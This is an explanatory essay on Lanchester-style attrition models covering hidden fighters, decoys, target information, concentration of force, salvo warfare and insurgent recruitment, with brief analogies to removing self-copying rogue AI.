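In the open, the two sides were evenly matched when βB₀² = ρR₀². If there are as many hiding places as Reds, so that P = R₀, Blue needs twice the kill rate it needed in the open, or 41% more men. At the start, Blue's average shot is as good as an aimed one. Blue falls behind later because it keeps firing into hiding places that have become empty.

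The kill rate Blue needs grows in proportion to P. The table shows what Blue needs against 500 equally good Reds, and what happens if Blue sends 10,000 men.

| Places to hide | Kill rate needed, relative to a fight in the open | Blues needed for an even fight | Blues lost out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (open ground) | 1 | 500 | 13 |
| 500 | 2 | 707 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 2,236 | 253 |
| 50,000 | 200 | 7,071 | 2,929 |
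| 500,000 | 2,000 | 22,361 | 10,000 |

In the bottom row, Blue loses its whole force and removes only 100 Reds. But if the hiding space is a hundred times larger, Blue needs only ten times as many Blues, because its strength still rises with the square of its numbers.

Blue's numbers therefore compound even though it cannot aim. If 500 Reds hide in 500 places, 1,000 Blues lose 293 men removing them all and 2,000 Blues lose 129, so the exchange ratio falls from 0.59 to 0.26 Blues lost per Red. Twice as many Blues clear the hiding places twice as fast, but the Reds already have plenty of targets, so they hit no more Blues per minute than before. Hiding increases Blue's losses per Red removed, but Blue can still reduce them by bringing more men.

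Extra men increase Red's effectiveness proportionally less when Red hides than when it fights in the open. If 2,000 Blues face Reds with 1,000 places to hide, doubling Red from 500 to 1,000 men roughly doubles Blue's losses, from 268 to 586. In the open, the same increase would roughly quadruple them, from 64 to 268. Extra guerrillas add to the fire on Blue, but they also make it more likely that Blue's blind shots will hit someone.

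A very small force can win if it hides well enough. Suppose ten ambushers attack 100 soldiers, and each ambusher is a thousand times as likely as a soldier to hit any particular opponent. With equally good weapons on both sides, that corresponds to 1,000 hiding places. The number of ambushers left when the last soldier falls is

R₀ − βB₀²/(2ρP) = 10 − 10,000/2,000 = 5

The soldiers lose twenty men for each ambusher they remove. In the open, 100 equally good soldiers would have beaten the ten, probably without losing anyone. Against the hidden ten, 141 soldiers would have made the fight even, and 200 would have won it with 141 left.

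Even a larger force takes a long time to finish off an opponent who hides. With Osipov's kill rate on both sides, 1,000 Blues need 75 units of time to reduce 500 Reds in 500 hiding places to the last five, compared with 14 units in the open. Going from five Reds to one takes another 28 units, twice as long as the whole battle in the open. Slavík and Švígler (2026) note in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* that the hidden side's numbers in this kind of model approach zero without reaching it.

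Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could defeat regular troops who were superior overall in numbers and weapons. The regulars could win with the right weapons, countertactics and group sizes for each engagement. But they had greatly outnumbered the guerrillas in the recent wars where they had succeeded, and Deitchman thought it would be extremely difficult to succeed with a lower ratio of regulars to guerrillas.

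### Decoys and bystanders

A fighter can also hide among people or objects that look like him. Gaver and Jacobs (1997), in *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys*, considered a peacekeeping force whose opponents mix with civilians. Their equations also apply to dummy tanks and other decoys.

If there are as many decoys as fighters and Blue cannot tell them apart, Blue wastes half its effort on the decoys. The decoys disappear as fast as the fighters, so the wasted share stays at one half, and the fight follows the square law with Blue's kill rate halved. The loss is greater if Blue also mistakes some fighters for decoys and leaves them alone.

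One might expect Blue to do better if it recognised every civilian and shot none of them, but in this model it does worse. Blue spends as much time examining a civilian as engaging a fighter. Since the civilians stay where they are while the fighters fall, they take up a growing share of its time. If Blue recognises every fighter too, and there are D civilians, the condition for an even fight is

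βB₀² = ρ(R₀² + 2R₀D)

With as many civilians as fighters, Blue needs three times, rather than twice, the kill rate it would need without civilians. When civilians far outnumber fighters, the R₀² term hardly matters and the condition becomes Deitchman's, with the number of civilians in place of the number of hiding places.

Gaver and Jacobs also calculated how many troops Blue would need to beat 100 fighters among 50 civilians, counting a side as beaten once it had fallen to 85% of its initial strength. The kill rates were equal, and Blue never shot a civilian. If Blue recognised every fighter, it lost with 120 troops and won with 130. If it recognised only 80%, it lost with 130 and won with 140.

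### More information or more force

Most forces that hunt a hidden enemy are neither blind nor fully informed. They may have patrols, aerial photographs or informers. In 2014 Moshe Kress and MacKay added this to Deitchman's model through a quantity called target information, written μ. It is the share of Blue's effort that is guided to a real target, and the rest is blind search. Red's losses become

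dR/dt = −βB(μ + (1 − μ)R/P)

If μ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and Blue has ordinary aimed fire. If μ is 0, the bracket equals R/P and the equation is Deitchman's. For values in between, dividing the equations and adding up the changes gives a longer condition for an even fight. When P = R₀, it is

βB₀² = 2ρR₀² [1/(1 − μ) + μ ln μ/(1 − μ)²]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If Blue can direct half its effort, the right-hand side is about 1.23ρR₀². Blue then needs a kill rate only 23% higher than in the open, compared with 100% higher if it searches blindly. The table gives the kill rate needed, relative to a fight in the open, for three sizes of hiding space.

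| Target information μ | P = R₀ | P = 100R₀ | P = 10,000R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.93 | 62 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kress and MacKay asked whether a force with a limited budget should buy information or firepower. More force will often be the better purchase. They found that a small percentage increase in the kill rate helps more than an equal percentage increase in target information. When P = R₀, even perfect information helps Blue no more than doubling its kill rate or increasing its numbers by 41%.

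The choice is very different when hiding places vastly outnumber the Reds, as they might with a few guerrillas in a large city or a few copies of a rogue AI among millions of computers. In the right-hand column, a Blue force that can direct 1% of its effort needs about 99 times the open-ground kill rate, while a blind force needs 20,000 times. To make up the difference with numbers alone, the blind force would have to be about fourteen times as large. Perfect information would help it as much as making it 141 times as large.

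Blind shots contribute almost nothing when P is so large, so Blue's effective kill rate is close to μβ. Doubling μ therefore raises that rate nearly as much as doubling β, though never more. Improving information is the better choice for a nearly blind force mainly because μ has so much room to rise. Raising μ from 1% to 10% may take a few good informers, while a tenfold increase in β could require an entirely new weapon. Once Blue can direct 80% of its effort, directing the remaining 20% would raise its effective kill rate by at most 25%.

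The model probably overstates Blue's effectiveness towards the end of the fight, because μ stays the same down to the last Red. In practice, fewer Reds leave fewer tracks and give informers less to report. If μ fell in proportion to R, the last Reds would again be as hard to find as in Deitchman's model. These equations also leave out the possibility that Blue's misdirected fire kills bystanders and brings Red new recruits.

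### Searchers who remember where they have looked

In Deitchman's equation, the chance of hitting a Red falls in proportion to R/P because Blue keeps returning to places it has already cleared. This makes sense if the Reds move between shots. If they stay put, Blue can record where it has searched and avoid searching there again.

Suppose ten Reds hide in 1,000 places. After Blue has searched half the places, it will on average have found five Reds, and the other five will be somewhere in the remaining 500. The next place has a 1% chance of holding a Red, just as the first one did. In general, the chance stays at R₀/P throughout, so

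dR/dt = −βBR₀/P

Red's losses no longer depend on how many Reds are left. The fight therefore follows the square law, with β reduced to βR₀/P, and the condition for an even fight becomes

βB₀² = ρR₀P

This is half of what Blue needs when it searches at random. The 100 soldiers who lost to ten ambushers, five of whom survived, would fight them to a draw if they remembered where they had looked. When 1,000 Blues face 500 Reds hiding in 1,000 places, a random search leads to a draw, but Blue wins with 707 men left if it remembers where it has looked. The search also ends after a definite time, because Blue runs out of places to search.

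Even with memory, the kill rate that Blue needs grows in proportion to P, so a large hiding space remains a problem. Memory also works only if all the Blues share one record, since otherwise they will repeat each other's work. A search must never miss a Red who is there, because Blue would cross his hiding place off the list and not come back. And the Reds must not slip into places that Blue has already cleared. Blue could post guards there, but that would leave fewer men for searching.

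### Attacks that give away a position

Ambushers can hide perfectly until they open fire, but after that the soldiers can start to work out where the shots are coming from. Marvin Schaffer, an analyst at RAND, described Deitchman's model as static for this reason. In Schaffer (1967), in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, the soldiers begin with area fire and gradually switch to aimed fire as they locate the ambushers. In the notation used here, their target information rises with time as

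μ = 1 − e^(−γt)

where γ measures how quickly they find their attackers. At the start μ is zero and the fight is Deitchman's, but if it goes on long enough it comes to follow the square law.

Schaffer calculated what would happen if 50 ambushers attacked 100 soldiers who were just as effective once they had clear targets. At first, the soldiers' fire was between 50 and 5,000 times less effective than it would eventually become. The size of this handicap made little difference to who won, provided the ambushers kept their discipline. The speed of the soldiers' recovery mattered much more. If no soldiers deserted or surrendered, they could win by reaching 20% of their full effectiveness within five minutes, or 40% within fifteen.

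Kress and MacKay's equation helps explain this result. Even a small amount of target information soon outweighs blind fire, so the number of hiding places stops mattering much. But the soldiers still needed superior numbers. With 75 men instead of 100, they had to reach 40% within five minutes, and with 50 they always lost.

Ambushers can leave before the soldiers find them. Schaffer counted an ambush as a success if the attackers did their damage and withdrew before the larger force could use its numbers. A series of short attacks would keep the fight in its opening minutes, when μ is close to zero, as long as the soldiers could not follow the attackers to their next hiding place.

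Blue might wait for Reds to attack and then try to catch them, rather than search for them. Suppose that each time a Red removes a Blue, there is a chance q that Blue catches and removes the attacker. Blue's losses are still ρR per unit of time, so Red's are qρR, and the exchange ratio is 1/q. If Blue catches one attacker in four, it loses four men for each Red, or 2,000 men to remove 500 Reds. A larger Blue force does not lower this ratio unless the extra men raise the chance of catching an attacker, for example by arriving sooner or closing off escape routes.

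The Reds can avoid exposing themselves by not attacking, but then they do no damage. Blue can search the hiding places without losing anyone, and extra Blues only make the search faster. Staying quiet helps Red if it can gain something from the delay, such as reinforcements, or if Blue is likely to give up and leave.

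## Concentration of force

A larger force also has to get its units into the fight. Units that arrive late, or that are stuck behind others without a target, add less to its strength than the square law assumes, and sometimes nothing.

### Armies that fight one at a time

Lanchester imagined an army of 50,000 men that meets two equally well-armed opponents in turn, one of 40,000 and one of 30,000. It beats the first with √(50,000² − 40,000²), or 30,000, men left, and then fights the second to a draw. Fighting separately, the two smaller armies have 70,000 men but only the strength of one army of 50,000. If they join up first, the ratio of their strength to the single army's is 49 to 25. They win with about 49,000 men left, so they lose about 21,000 men instead of all 70,000.

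In general, forces of a, b and c men that fight one after another are worth √(a² + b² + c²) men who fight together. Dividing a force more finely weakens it further. A thousand men are worth 316 if they arrive in ten groups of 100, and only 100 if they arrive in a hundred groups of ten.

Lanchester used this rule to argue against splitting Britain's battleships between separate fleets in the Channel and the Mediterranean. If an enemy could attack either half with its full strength, Britain would need √2 times as many ships, or about 40% more, for the same security. Even that might not be enough, because the enemy could defeat one half, go home for repairs and come out again, and because the crews of the first half would know they were hopelessly outnumbered.

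Dividing a force weakens it here because the opponent stays together. If 1,000 Blues and 500 Reds both split into halves that fight separately, Blue loses 67 men in each battle, for the same total of 134 as in a single battle. Under the linear law, dividing a force does not weaken it even against a united opponent. The armies of 40,000 and 30,000 would have 20,000 men left after beating the army of 50,000, whether they fought together or separately.

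One of Lanchester's historical examples was Napoleon's defeat of two Austrian armies near Verona before they could join forces. Such victories are good evidence that concentration helps, but they can't establish that a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers.

### Nelson's plan for Trafalgar

Lanchester also applied the square law to a memorandum that the British admiral Horatio Nelson wrote shortly before the battle of Trafalgar in October 1805. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. By custom, the fleets would have formed parallel lines and fought ship against ship. If all the ships were equally good, Britain's strength would have been 40², or 1,600, against 46², or 2,116. The British would have lost every ship, and the enemy would have had about 23 left, the square root of the difference of 516.

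Nelson planned to cut the enemy's line in half instead. Two columns of sixteen ships would attack the 23 ships at the rear, while a smaller column of eight kept the front half from coming to help. Sailing ships turned so slowly that the leading ones might need hours to get back into the fight. The sums for two separate battles are

British: 32² + 8² = 1,088

French and Spanish: 23² + 23² = 1,058

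At the rear, 32 British ships beat 23 enemy ships and have about 22.2 left. At the front, the British lose all eight of their ships, and about 21.6 enemy ships survive. When the two groups of survivors meet, the British win with √30, or about 5.5, ships left.

The eight ships were there to keep the front half out of the first battle, although they remove fewer than two opponents. If all 40 had attacked the rear half and then the front half, the British would have won with about 23 ships left, but only if the front half had stayed out of the first battle on its own.

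Lanchester noticed that an even split gives a divided enemy the least possible strength. He also noticed that a fleet needs 23 × √2, or about 32.5, ships to match both halves in turn, which is very close to Nelson's 32. He suggested that Nelson must have had some equivalent rule. The evidence for this is thin, because columns of sixteen, sixteen and eight are also simple fractions of 40. An experienced admiral could see the value of attacking part of a line without calculating squares. The French commander, Villeneuve, had told his staff to expect Nelson to break their line and overwhelm the rear.

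These figures describe a plan, not the actual battle, so the British victory is not a test of the square law. In the battle, 27 British ships faced 33 and attacked in two columns instead of three, and a very light wind helped keep the front of the enemy's line out of the action. The calculation also assumes equal gunnery and seamanship, although Lanchester thought the British were better at both.

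### Narrow passes

Lanchester quoted Macaulay's lines about a narrow path on which three men could stop a thousand, but thought that they belonged to the warfare of the past. Firearms have not done away with narrow places, however. Suppose Blue has to come through a mountain pass in single file, while all the Reds wait around the exit and can fire at the column. Only the leading Blue can fire back, so

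dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −β

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one gives an exchange ratio of ρR/β, which does not contain B. Adding up the losses as before shows that Blue loses ρR₀²/(2β) men in clearing the exit. That is 5,000 men against 100 equally good defenders and 20,000 against 200. The force Blue needs therefore grows with the square of Red's numbers. Extra Blues replace those who fall, but they neither reduce the losses nor speed up the fight.

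A wider exit helps Blue far more than a longer column does. If ten Blue soldiers can come out side by side, about 500 are enough to match the 100 defenders.

In this model, three ordinary defenders would match only four or five attackers. To stop Macaulay's thousand, each defender would need about 220 times an attacker's kill rate, compared with about 111,000 times in the open.

### When attackers crowd around a target

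A pass limits how many Blues can fight at all. In other battles there is plenty of room overall, but only so many attackers can reach any one opponent. Let k be the largest number of Blues that can usefully work on one Red at the same time. With R Reds left, at most kR Blues have something to do, so

dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −β min(B, kR)

As long as Blue has fewer than k units per Red, the cap makes no difference and the square law holds. Once Blue has more, each side's losses are proportional to R, and the exchange ratio is

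dB/dR = ρ/(βk)

This is the linear law with Blue's kill rate multiplied by k. When k is 1, the law describes the duels of ancient warfare. In battle, k depends on the weapons and the terrain. For AI agents removing a rogue copy, it depends on how many agents can usefully work on one machine.

Any fight that Blue is winning eventually reaches the cap, because the number of Blues per Red keeps rising. Suppose 1,000 Blues fight 500 equally good Reds and k is 4. Blue starts with two men per Red, so the square law applies until 894 Blues face 224 Reds. From then on, Blue loses one man for every four Reds lost, or another 56. The table gives Blue's total losses against 500 Reds for different caps and starting numbers of Blues.

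| Blues at start | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 161 | 138 | 134 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 73 | 64 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 51 | 31 |
| 8,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 50 | 16 |

In each column with a cap, Blue's losses reach their minimum when it starts with k men per Red. Doubling Blue's force beyond that point neither reduces its losses nor shortens the fight. With Osipov's kill rate of 0.04 and k = 4, half of the remaining Reds fall every 4.3 units of time, however many Blues are waiting. To do better, Blue has to raise k, improve its weapons or protect its men.

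Longer range is one way to raise k. The guns of sailing ships reached only about 1,000 to 1,200 yards, but Lanchester doubted that the short range mattered much, because one fleet probably never outnumbered the other by more than two to one. The table supports that view for caps of four or more. By 1914 battleships fought at four or five miles, and he thought that distance removed any practical limit. He expected the same of aircraft, which can attack from above and below as well as from every side.

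The square law sets no limit on what crowding a battlefield can achieve. According to *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, the modeller Joshua Epstein raised this objection in 1985 and also complained that Lanchester's armies never retreat. Capping the force ratio at k answers the objection about crowding. The number of Reds removed per Blue lost becomes (β/ρ) × min(B/R, k), which rises with B/R until the ratio reaches k and then stays level. But the square law then no longer holds in the fights where one side's superiority is greatest.

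Epstein preferred to replace the equations. *Epstein's Adaptive Model of War* sets out a model in which the analyst chooses a formula for the exchange ratio, which may be a constant. Defenders retreat faster when their daily losses exceed what they will tolerate, and attackers press less hard when theirs do. Retreat reduces losses on both sides, but the defenders lose territory. The model is closer to how armies behave, but it can't predict how far extra numbers lower the exchange ratio, because the analyst's choice of formula already determines that.

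### Which opponents to attack first

Even a force with every weapon in range can waste its effort on the wrong targets. Suppose the Reds consist of 100 riflemen and 50 machine-gunners. A gunner does four times as much damage as a rifleman but is just as easy to hit, and the Blues are equal to the riflemen. The order in which Blue attacks them then makes a large difference:

| Blue's choice of targets | Blues needed for an even fight |
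|---|---|
| All the gunners, then the riflemen | 173 |
| Everyone, in proportion to their numbers | 212 |
| All the riflemen, then the gunners | 245 |

A force of 200 Blues wins with 100 men left if it attacks the gunners first, but loses if it uses either of the other methods.

Kyle Lin and MacKay proved a general rule for a uniform force facing several types of opponent. MacKay (2018) explains in *Lanchester models of mixed & multilateral fights* that the force should multiply the rate at which each type kills by the rate at which that type can be killed. It should direct all its fire at the type with the highest product until none are left, then move to the next. Any departure from this order causes losses that the force cannot make up later. The most dangerous type does not always come first. If armour made the gunners eight times as hard to hit, their product would fall to half that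 of the riflemen, and Blue should shoot the riflemen first.

MacKay notes that when both sides contain several types, attacking the enemy's types one at a time is not generally best, and each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The rule assumes that the whole force can fire at the same type. If only k Blues can usefully attack each gunner, any surplus Blues might as well fire at the riflemen.

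### Several strongholds at once

Sometimes a force has to divide. Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents*, considered a government that must assign its soldiers to several insurgent strongholds in advance and cannot move survivors between battles. One of their examples was the 2006 war in Lebanon, where the Israeli army greatly outnumbered Hezbollah but could not find most of its fighters, who had spread out among villages and small towns.

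Each stronghold has a threshold T, the number of soldiers needed to fight its defenders to a draw. If the government sends x soldiers and x is greater than T, then √(x² − T²) of them survive. Kaplan and colleagues showed that a government with enough soldiers to take all its chosen strongholds loses fewest if it divides them in proportion to the thresholds. For example, suppose it has 800 soldiers and faces thresholds of 100 and 300. It loses 107 soldiers in all if it sends 200 and 600, but 148 if it sends 400 to each. If the whole force could attack the larger stronghold first and then the smaller one, it would lose only 65.

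The government may also do better to leave a stronghold alone. A force of 101 soldiers could defeat insurgents with a threshold of 100, but most of the soldiers would die. If the insurgents would otherwise kill 50 civilians, the government must send more than 125 soldiers for victory to save lives overall.

The insurgents also choose how to distribute their fighters. Kaplan and colleagues found that insurgents should gather in one stronghold if the government knows exactly where each fighter is. Otherwise, they should generally spread out so that the government needs as many soldiers as possible to win every battle.

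Deitchman's model of hidden fighters helps to explain the difference. Suppose there are 400 insurgents, equal in quality to the government's soldiers. In the open, the government needs 400 soldiers to match them, whether they are all in one village or split evenly among four, so spreading out gains the insurgents nothing. Now suppose each village has 5,000 hiding places. The government needs 2,000 soldiers to match the insurgents if they are all in one village, but 1,000 per village, or 4,000 in all, if they are split evenly among four. The insurgents lose this advantage if the government can attack the villages one at a time with its whole force, because it then needs only √(4 × 1,000²), or 2,000, soldiers.

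### Fights with more than two sides

In a conflict with three or more sides, each side has to decide how to divide its fire among its enemies. Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, assumed that every side wants to keep as many of its own units as it can and leave its enemies with as few as possible. They proved that either one side is strong enough to beat all the others combined, or the fighting wears every side down to nothing.

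If all kill rates are equal, a side can defeat all its opponents together when it outnumbers them combined. A side with 100 units beats opponents with 60 and 30 and has about 44 units left, but it can't beat the combined force of opponents with 60 and 50. If those two fought each other, their combined numbers could soon fall below the largest side's, so they have good reason to attack it instead. Once it weakens, they can go back to fighting each other. As long as the sides keep switching targets like this, none gets far enough ahead to win.

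The same result holds for a version of the linear law in which a side does constant damage until its last unit falls. But the result depends heavily on what the sides want. Kress and colleagues also considered sides that care only about slowing their own losses. In that case, the weakest side tends to gain because it threatens the others least.

A three-way duel works in a similar way. MacKay describes three marksmen who hit with 80%, 60% and 40% of their shots. Chance decides who shoots next, and the shooter always aims at the best remaining opponent. The best marksman wins least often, 8 times in 27, because both opponents aim at him first. The middle one wins 9 times in 27 and the worst wins 10.

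None of these models allows for a truce. In the model of Kress and colleagues, the sides also have to watch the balance closely enough to respond before one gets too far ahead.

### Drone swarms and time within range

In practice, units move in and out of range, and their effect depends on how long they stay in range. The models so far leave this out and treat a unit as either in the fight or out of it. *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026) adds distance and movement to the equations. It uses a partial differential equation (PDE), which can track the number of drones at each place and moment.

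In their model, a swarm flies along a line towards a target, past fixed defences and defending drones that turn and chase it. The attackers do not shoot back. In one set of simulations, both kinds of defence had the same effectiveness and range. About 55% of the attackers got past when they faced only fixed defences, and about 10% survived when they faced only chasing drones. The chasing drones did better because they stayed within range for much longer.

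With both defences in place, 5.7% of the attackers survived. That is close to 10% of 55%, so each defence removed roughly the same fraction of the attackers whether or not the other was there. Combining the defences produced little of the compounding seen with riflemen, because these attackers had no fire to reduce.

Packing the defenders together did not always help. With fixed defences, it made the fight shorter and more intense, but about as many attackers got through. Short-range drones that chased the swarm did better in a moderately spread-out formation than in a tight one, which trailed too far behind the swarm to engage it fully.

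Randow and colleagues also studied interceptors that destroy themselves when they attack. With unlimited range, no fixed defences and one interceptor lost per attacker, the fight follows the linear law. If range is limited, the defenders must choose when to use their interceptors. Attacking early gives them more time to engage the swarm, but waiting until it has passed the fixed defences leaves fewer attackers to use interceptors on.

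The paper presents these results as illustrations of how the model behaves, not as predictions. The figures were not fitted to combat data, and a swarm confined to a line cannot attack from several directions or fly around a defence.

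## Targetable opponents and lasting losses

Under the square law, Blue's superior numbers protect it because Reds who are put out of action stop shooting. At Osipov's kill rate, 500 Reds hit 20 Blues per unit of time. If they kept up that rate for the 13.7 units that 1,000 Blues need to beat them, Blue would lose about 275 men instead of 134.

Blue gets this protection only if it can reach the Reds, if removing them weakens Red, and if Red does not replace them as fast as they fall. Being able to aim is not enough. Riflemen may clearly see gunners on a distant hill but be unable to hit them, and a commander with large reserves can replace each man who falls.

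Suppose Red always keeps 500 men in the line in this way. A Blue force of 1,000 loses 20 men per unit of time, so it lasts 50 units and removes 1,000 Reds. A force of 2,000 lasts 100 units and removes 4,000. In both cases Blue loses its whole force and still faces 500 Reds, so extra Blues help only if they can outlast Red's reserves. The exchange ratio, Blue losses per Red removed, falls from 1 to 0.5. This looks like compounding, but the ratio is misleading because it counts removals that did not last.

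The choice of unit also matters. In *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, Hughes (1992) treated aircraft carriers as the fighting units in the Pacific battles of the Second World War and their planes as "expendable shots". In the five big carrier battles, the Americans lost an average of 40% of their aircraft and the Japanese 60%. Many of these planes were aboard a carrier when it was hit, or had no carrier to land on when they returned.

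How long a loss has to last depends on the length of the conflict. Hughes, a US Navy captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, counted ships put out of action instead of ships sunk, because sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it. A disabled ship is harmless for the rest of the battle, but its navy may repair it and return it to combat later in the war.

### One-sided attrition

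If the Reds cannot hurt Blue, ρ is zero and Blue's numbers stay constant. With clear targets, Red's numbers fall by βB per unit of time, so Blue takes R₀/(βB) units of time to remove them all. At Osipov's kill rate, 1,000 Blues remove 500 Reds in 12.5 units of time, 2,000 in 6.25 and 4,000 in about 3.1. The exchange ratio is zero each time, so extra Blues cannot reduce Blue's losses. They shorten the fight, but the total effort, measured as the number of Blues multiplied by the time, stays the same.

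Clearing the Reds quickly can still be valuable if they are harming somebody else. Suppose each Red does one unit of damage per unit of time until Blue removes it. The total damage is then R₀²/(2βB), or 3,125 units when 1,000 Blues clear 500 Reds in the open. Doubling Blue's force halves the damage, and starting when there are only 250 Reds cuts it to a quarter. If the Reds hide among P places and Blue searches at random, the damage is R₀P/(βB), or 6,250 units with 500 hiding places. In that case, doubling Blue's force or starting when there are only 250 Reds would each halve the damage.

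### Replacement

Guerrillas can recruit, malware can spread, and a rogue AI might copy itself. Suppose that each Red produces g new Reds per unit of time, and that Blue searches the hiding places at random without suffering losses. Then

dR/dt = gR − βBR/P = (g − βB/P)R

The expression in brackets is Red's net growth rate. Red shrinks only if βB/P is greater than g, so Blue needs more than gP/β units. If there are 10,000 hiding places (P = 10,000), Blue's kill rate is 0.04 (β = 0.04), and each Red unit makes one new Red unit every 100 units of time (g = 0.01), Blue needs more than 2,500 units.

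| Blues | Net change in Reds per unit of time | Units of time to go from 500 Reds to one | Reds removed on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +0.2% | never | no limit |
| 2,500 | 0 | never | no limit |
| 3,000 | −0.2% | 3,107 | 2,994 |
| 5,000 | −1% | 621 | 998 |
| 10,000 | −3% | 207 | 665 |

Just above the threshold, a few more Blues greatly shorten the time needed to remove all the Reds. A force of 3,000 has to remove six Reds for every one initially present, because the remaining Reds keep multiplying during the long search. Far above the threshold, the time is roughly inversely proportional to B, as in one-sided attrition without growth.

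Blue's numbers are not squared here because these Reds do not shoot, so removing them does not help the other Blues survive. Twice as many Blues can therefore cope with only twice the growth rate or twice as many hiding places.

The number of Reds does not affect the threshold, because growth and removal are both proportional to it. But luck matters when there are very few Reds. If 2,000 Blues are looking for a single Red, and copying and discovery happen at random, there is an 80% chance that they will eliminate it and all its descendants. With ten Reds at the start, the chance of eliminating them all is about 11%.

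If the Reds are instead in plain view, Blue removes βB of them per unit of time however many there are, while Red's growth still rises with its numbers. With the same rates, 2,500 Blues remove 100 Reds per unit of time, which is enough to defeat any force smaller than 10,000. A larger force grows faster than they can remove it, so Blue gains a great deal by acting early.

If the hidden Reds also shoot back, Blue's force shrinks and may fall below the threshold during the fight. Blue's losses are ρR per unit of time, as in Deitchman's ambush. Dividing the two equations and adding up the changes gives the condition for an even fight:

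β(B₀ − gP/β)² = 2ρR₀P

This is Deitchman's condition, except that only the Blues above the threshold count towards the square. Against 500 equally good Reds with 10,000 hiding places, Blue needs 3,162 men if Red cannot grow. If Red grows at the rate used above, Blue needs another 2,500, or 5,662 in all.

### Attacks that bring in recruits

So far, Red's growth has not depended on Blue's actions. In *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, Kress and Szechtman (2009) considered a government whose misdirected attacks hurt civilians and drive some of them to join the insurgents. Any fire not guided by target information μ falls at random on a population of P people, R of whom are insurgents.

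In a simple version, μ is constant and each bystander casualty produces θ recruits. The number of insurgents then changes at the rate

dR/dt = −βB[μ + (1 − μ)R/P] + θβB(1 − μ)(1 − R/P)

Suppose one person joins the insurgency for every twenty bystanders hit, so θ is 0.05. A blind shot removes R/P insurgents on average and creates about 0.05 new ones, so the insurgency grows whenever fewer than one person in 21 is an insurgent.

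Guided shots can make up for this if there are enough of them. The government can eliminate the insurgents only if μ is greater than θ/(1 + θ), which is about 4.8% in this example. In a population of 100,000, soldiers who can direct 5% of their effort can wipe out the insurgency if it does not overwhelm them first. If they can direct only 4%, the insurgency settles at about 794 people. The formula for that level does not include B, so doubling the number of soldiers only makes the insurgency reach it sooner. The government must also keep replacing the soldiers it loses to those 794 insurgents, or it loses the war.

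In the fuller model, information gets worse as the insurgents become fewer. Even if μ starts high, it eventually falls so low that further attacks recruit more people than they remove. Kress and Szechtman concluded that force could at best contain the insurgency at a fixed level, and they presented this as a best case for the government.

The result holds only if bystander casualties produce recruits, information declines as insurgents become scarce, and soldiers keep firing at the same rate when they do not know whom they are hitting. A government can most easily change the last of these conditions. If its soldiers attacked only identified targets, then under these equations there would be no bystander casualties and no recruits, and the insurgency would shrink, though more and more slowly. Real insurgencies also recruit for other reasons, so the government would again have to remove insurgents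 faster than new ones join.

### Strikes that land all at once

Removing a Red does not protect Blue from missiles that the Red has already fired. Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, made this point in his first law of salvo warfare: exchanges of salvos are separate pulses of combat power, so they should be calculated event by event. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) sets out his laws.

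The table shows what happens to the square law as each salvo becomes more powerful. Blue faces 500 equally good Reds, both sides fire at the same moment, and the survivors then fire again.

| Opponents each unit removes per salvo | Blues lost, starting with 1,000 | Blues lost, starting with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous fire | 134 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 159 | 91 |
| 0.25 | 195 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 |
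| 1 | 500 | 500 |

In the bottom two rows, Blue's first salvo removes all of Red's force, but Red has already fired its own first salvo, so doubling Blue's force does not reduce Blue's losses.

Hughes found that the bottom row fitted the four carrier battles of 1942, in which one carrier's planes could put about one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers and two attacked each other at the same time, the larger side would win but lose two of its three ships. Under continuous fire it would have lost the equivalent of only 0.76 of a ship. If the two carriers attacked first, they would leave only one opponent able to fight and would then have the advantage. If the three attacked first, they would put both opponents out of action and lose nothing.

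Missiles differ from shells in that ships can shoot them down. In Hughes's model, which also appeared in Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, suppose every ship fires f accurate missiles per salvo, intercepts d incoming ones, and needs s hits to put it out of action. The losses from one exchange are

Blue ships lost = (fR − dB)/s

Red ships lost = (fB − dR)/s

A negative result counts as zero, and neither side can lose more ships than it has. Each side can also have its own values of f, d and s.

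Suppose each ship fires four missiles, can intercept two, and can take two hits. When six Blue ships meet five Red ones, Red fires 20 missiles and Blue intercepts 12, so eight hits put four Blue ships out of action. Blue's 24 missiles disable all five Red ships. With eight ships, Blue would lose two, and with ten it would lose none. Numbers compound here too, but through shared defence, because the extra ships intercept missiles from the first salvo onwards.

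If the five Red ships fire first, however, the six Blues lose four ships before they can reply. The remaining two fire eight missiles, but Red can intercept ten, so Blue does no damage. Red's next salvo destroys them. By firing first, Red wins without losses instead of losing its whole force. Blue would need a seventh ship to survive the surprise and win.

Armstrong (2014), in *The salvo combat model with a sequential exchange of fire*, applied a version of the salvo model with random hits to the Battle of the Coral Sea. His results suggest that attacking first would have helped the American force more than an extra carrier. Jehu Chase had already advised in 1902 that the side with weaker guns use its rams or torpedoes as early as possible, because sudden destruction changes the outcome least near the end of a battle.

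Hughes still concluded that numbers were the most consistently useful attribute of a fleet. To match an opponent with twice as many ships, a fleet needs ships that are twice as good at striking, at intercepting and at surviving hits. But he found that results became unstable when a salvo was powerful compared with what the ships could withstand. Finding the enemy first then becomes crucial, and spreading out may be safer than massing.

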